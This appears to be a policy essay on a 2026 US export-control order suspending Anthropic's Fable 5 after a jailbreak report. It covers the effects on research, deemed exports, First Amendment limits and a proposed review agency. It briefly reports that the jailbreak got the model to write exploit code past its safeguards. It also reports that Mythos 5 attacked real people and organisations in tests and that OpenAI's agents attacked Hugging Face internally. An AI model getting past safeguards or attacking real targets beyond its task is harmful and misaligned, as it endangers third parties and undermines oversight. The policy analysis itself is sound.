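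Sacks described the jailbreak as making a "cyber weapon" operable. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much more ordinary request for the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

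Anthropic published more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

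Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and it is still unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claims before the government acted. But others can repeat the comparison on publicly available models. If Anthropic is right, the order couldn't have kept this ability from foreign attackers, because they could have used Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government could not switch off.

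The government's concern may still have had some basis. The safeguards were supposed to block this kind of request, and someone who can get past them once may later find a more dangerous way to do it. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

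### Foreign researchers at Anthropic

The order covered Anthropic's own employees. Under the "deemed export" rule that Rozenshtein describes, when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in its American office, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign, so the rule mainly affected people on work visas.

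This is the clearest case in 2026 of a restriction on access also restricting research. A foreign researcher at Anthropic could still read papers, write about AI and run experiments on Claude Opus 4.8, but she couldn't legally run Fable 5 to find out why its safeguards had failed, or examine its weights (its trained parameters). Such work is much of the job for someone employed to study the newest models. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thought such a rule would eventually make it hard for American laboratories to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

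Nationality is also a poor test of who can safely handle a dangerous model. Under the letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give Fable 5 access to a Canadian safety researcher it had employed for years, but not to sell access to an American it knew nothing about. A government worried about spies has some reason to consider nationality, but it usually considers other things too when it grants a security clearance.

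Anthropic did not say in either statement how many staff the order affected, so it is hard to tell how much research it interrupted. The restriction was also short. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and to both their foreign employees and its own. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the exemption, which expressly covers deemed exports. Officials could evidently treat a company's researchers differently from other users, and they could have done so in the first letter.

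The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and the only researchers outside Anthropic it helped were those working for approved organisations. While Fable 5 was off, neither American nor foreign professors could study it. The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but as a foreign government body it now needed a licence too. By late July the institute had access to Mythos 5, and in its tests the model attacked real people and organisations. If the order had lasted another month, it would have prevented those attacks, but the institute wouldn't have discovered that the model behaved this way.

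### The return of Fable 5 and the limits on Mythos 5

The government lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more slowly, starting with a set of American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. After the controls ended, the company said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. The government thus kept some influence over access to Mythos 5 even without an export order.

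Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign technical staff to help test them. It said it would quickly report serious jailbreaks to the government and set aside a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. But companies that want to avoid another shutdown have an obvious reason to volunteer, regardless of the executive order's provisions on licensing.

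The promises affect deployment more than research, and some would help research. Government testers would get more time with new models and could consult Anthropic's experts. Other researchers would benefit less unless the government published what it learned.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI faced a milder restriction on deployment that summer. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks. The company complied without a letter from the Commerce Department, but objected to making such delays the norm.

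In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) argues that the case exposed a gap in the 30-day limit, because nobody had defined when the period started, what would justify extending it or what happened when it ended. She thinks companies complied because they expected resisting to hurt them more than complying would.

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it was due at the beginning of August. The White House said it would keep the result secret. By then about 100 organisations had approved access to the restricted models, but the government had not published how it chose them. De Mooy worries that small firms, civil society groups and researchers will never have the standing to negotiate a place on the list. Soon after Trump signed the order, his administration also reportedly told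 CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

That affects research more than the 30-day delay does. If an American laboratory shares a new model only with approved partners, outside researchers depend on CAISI's reports to learn what the model can do. If they have neither the model nor the reports, they have to rely on what the developer chooses to say.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on such sharing would seriously hinder the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on American developers for frontier models to test.

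Open-weight models pose a particular problem for review before release. If officials find a problem in Fable 5 after launch, Anthropic can block the requests that cause it. A company that has published its model's weights can't do that, so the only effective review comes before publication. This is a good reason to examine open-weight models more carefully, but it also makes a secret standard more troubling, because a refusal could stop other scientists from ever working with the weights.

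On 29 September Trump and the chiefs of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it doesn't legally restrict use, deployment, development or research.

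### October to December

In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael told The Information that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). "You can't give models the control over humans," he said. He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. His remarks show that a senior official saw the controls as a way to discipline American companies, whereas their usual purpose is to keep technology from foreign rivals. They don't show that the Commerce Department was planning another order, because Michael doesn't run it.

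The next restriction was on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department published a rule that limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Sellers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department thinks are more likely than other countries to pass them on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule's main purpose is to restrict development in China, and nothing in it is aimed at academic research, but a Brazilian university that wants its own advanced chips would need its supplier to get a licence.

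The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule had put the weights of some AI models on the list of controlled technology, but nobody enforced it, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. Without such a listing, the most obvious way for Commerce to control another model quickly is to send another letter to a single company.

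By December the future of the chip controls was also uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects an outcome somewhere between enforcing them firmly and trading them away in negotiations with China. A government that might trade away its restrictions will find it harder to convince other countries that they exist to prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

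The June order's legal basis was weak, mainly because Anthropic's customers never receive its models. They send a prompt to a server, usually in the United States, and get an answer back. Export law could apply to three different parts of this exchange:

- The weights are the easiest to control, because anyone who has them can run the model without Anthropic. But ordinary customers never see them. A rule on weights would mostly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.
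- An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. It would suit a rule against particular dangerous answers better than a ban on every answer.
- Access to the model is what Lutnick's letter restricted, and it is the hardest to fit into the law.

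A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling a conversation with Fable 5 a release would stretch the term considerably. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access to controlled technology, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

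Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can distil a model they have access to, so selling access may gradually transfer the technology. The Harvard analysis compares this with software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on deemed exports don't cover that version. The comparison probably understates the risk, because a much smaller model picked up much of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical skill through distillation. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so Commerce could use it to justify a limit on bulk access, though hardly a ban on ordinary use by foreigners.

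The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. It didn't explain which of those uses Fable 5 would help, or why the restriction needed to apply so broadly, including to Canada and Japan. Another provision it cited, which allows temporary controls on emerging technology, fits better, but Commerce would still have to show that access is an export.

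On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order because of the "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its authority under the export-control statute, among other laws. The court did not settle the matter, because Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

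The dispute therefore ended like the case over the hydrogen-bomb article and Bernstein's case over encryption: the government lifted or relaxed the restriction before a higher court could rule on it. Commerce can still send a similar letter, and a company that receives one won't know whether the letter is lawful.

### What the First Amendment protects

The Constitution's protection of speech is strongest for publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, because the government had not justified suppressing them in advance. A researcher who describes a new training algorithm in a paper would have a similar defence.

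Code has less protection because it also does things. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is speech, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) but upheld a ban on a magazine posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court treated the ban as a limit on what the program did, not on the ideas it expressed.

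The law on model weights is largely untested. Publishing weights resembles ordinary scientific communication because it lets others check results and build on them, but people can't read weights as an argument and use them mainly to make a computer do something. If courts followed *Corley*, they would probably accept a restriction on publishing weights that was aimed at a serious danger and didn't forbid much harmless publication. A general ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain size would be harder to defend, because it would cover many models that pose no such danger.

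Using a model might be protected too. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from some controls. Americans also have a constitutional right to receive information, even from abroad. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1965 when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. But the Court has also said that foreigners outside the United States have no rights under the Constitution. The June order was therefore most vulnerable to legal challenge where it affected people inside the country, such as Legion's staff and Anthropic's foreign researchers.

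But the First Amendment would protect those researchers' papers much better than their experiments. Running a model in a laboratory is not clearly speech, so the government may be able to deny researchers access to the models they need for a paper, even if it can't forbid the paper itself.

Export law exempts most published technology and software, as well as the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. This protects a lot of university work but does little for Anthropic's foreign staff, because companies keep much of their research private. The exception for published material also helps explain why open-weight models have largely escaped export controls. Another reason, which Reddie mentions, is that nobody can contain a model after publication. It is odd for a policy based on danger that the government controlled Fable 5, when Anthropic can monitor its users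 and switch it off, but the export rules mostly exempt published models that nobody can switch off.

### Acting quickly on partial evidence

The government's best defence of the June order is that it couldn't wait for proof. This can be reasonable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a jailbreak would let attackers do $5 billion of damage before anyone fixed it, and that switching the model off would cost $100 million. If the shutdown prevented all of the damage, it would be worthwhile if the report had more than a 2 per cent chance of being right, and officials would be reckless to wait until they were 90 per cent sure.

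Suppose that attackers could do 95 per cent of the same damage with other models. The shutdown would then prevent only $250 million in damage, and the report would need a 40 per cent chance of being right to justify it. If other models were just as useful to attackers, the shutdown would prevent nothing, even if the report was entirely true. The government therefore most needed to know what GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do with the same request, and testers could probably have found out in a day or two.

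On this reasoning, officials could defend a pause of a few days, but 18 days is much harder to justify. Acting also carried some risk, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. A group of critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had seen Amazon's findings and thought the questions were what "normal defenders would ask AI".

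Secrecy made the decision harder to check. The American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out, yet Commerce disabled it within a day of a company's complaint. Officials may have had good reasons to keep the jailbreak secret, but they had much less reason to conceal the standard. De Mooy notes that export rules on encryption and computers used public thresholds, such as key length, for decades, so companies could tell whether they needed a licence even though the government's own testing methods stayed classified. Anthropic had no such threshold, and it warned that withdrawing models for narrow jailbreaks like this one would "essentially halt" new releases at every frontier company.

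A power with no published standard is also easy to use against companies that officials dislike. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, which came less than four months after the Pentagon had tried to blacklist Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable hacking skills. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge wrote in August, about the blacklisting dispute, that an "empty invocation of national security" doesn't entitle the government to punish its critics.

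That ruling wasn't about the June order, and there is an innocent explanation for the difference in treatment. Amazon had reported a problem with Anthropic's model but not with OpenAI's. The government also lifted the controls fairly quickly, which it had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to hurt the company. The evidence isn't strong enough to show retaliation, but it does show that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had a good way to find out whether officials were treating the company fairly.

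### A review agency

Rasser wants Congress to replace this process with a permanent AI security review agency. It would have emergency powers written for AI, enough money and staff, and safeguards against capture by industry. It would apply the same process to every developer whose models raised similar concerns. He also wants America's allies to recognise each other's reviews eventually.

Such an agency could have handled Amazon's report much better. Its staff could have tried the same prompts on rival models before deciding how serious the problem was. If they were still worried, they could have told Anthropic to block that kind of request while they investigated, and let hundreds of millions of people keep using the model for everything else.

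The usual objection is that the industry would capture the agency or politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that the process in June was already open to both problems, because one company's unverified claim led the government to shut down another company's product. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers the present arrangement, but a weaker one to R Street, which objects to the government having a kill-switch at all. A statute would make that power permanent and put it on firmer legal ground. And if the president could dismiss the agency's head at will, the agency would be only as independent as he allowed.

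The details of the law would matter more than the agency's existence. De Mooy's proposals would remove much of the discretion that made what happened in June so troubling. Officials would have to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, explain each decision in writing and allow an appeal. Each review would have a deadline, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. An understaffed agency might miss a deadline and let a dangerous model through, but the deadlines would also give Congress a reason to fund enough staff.

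An agency like this would license the deployment of models and wouldn't have to decide who may build or study them. Congress could protect research further by writing the exemption from Lutnick's second letter into law, so that a developer's staff could keep working on a restricted model regardless of nationality if they followed the same security rules. Amodei's later proposal to regulate training and internal use makes such an exemption more important. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review that began only when a company wanted to sell a model would come too late to prevent that kind of attack. But an agency with power over internal use could also stop the experiments that researchers need to make a model safe.
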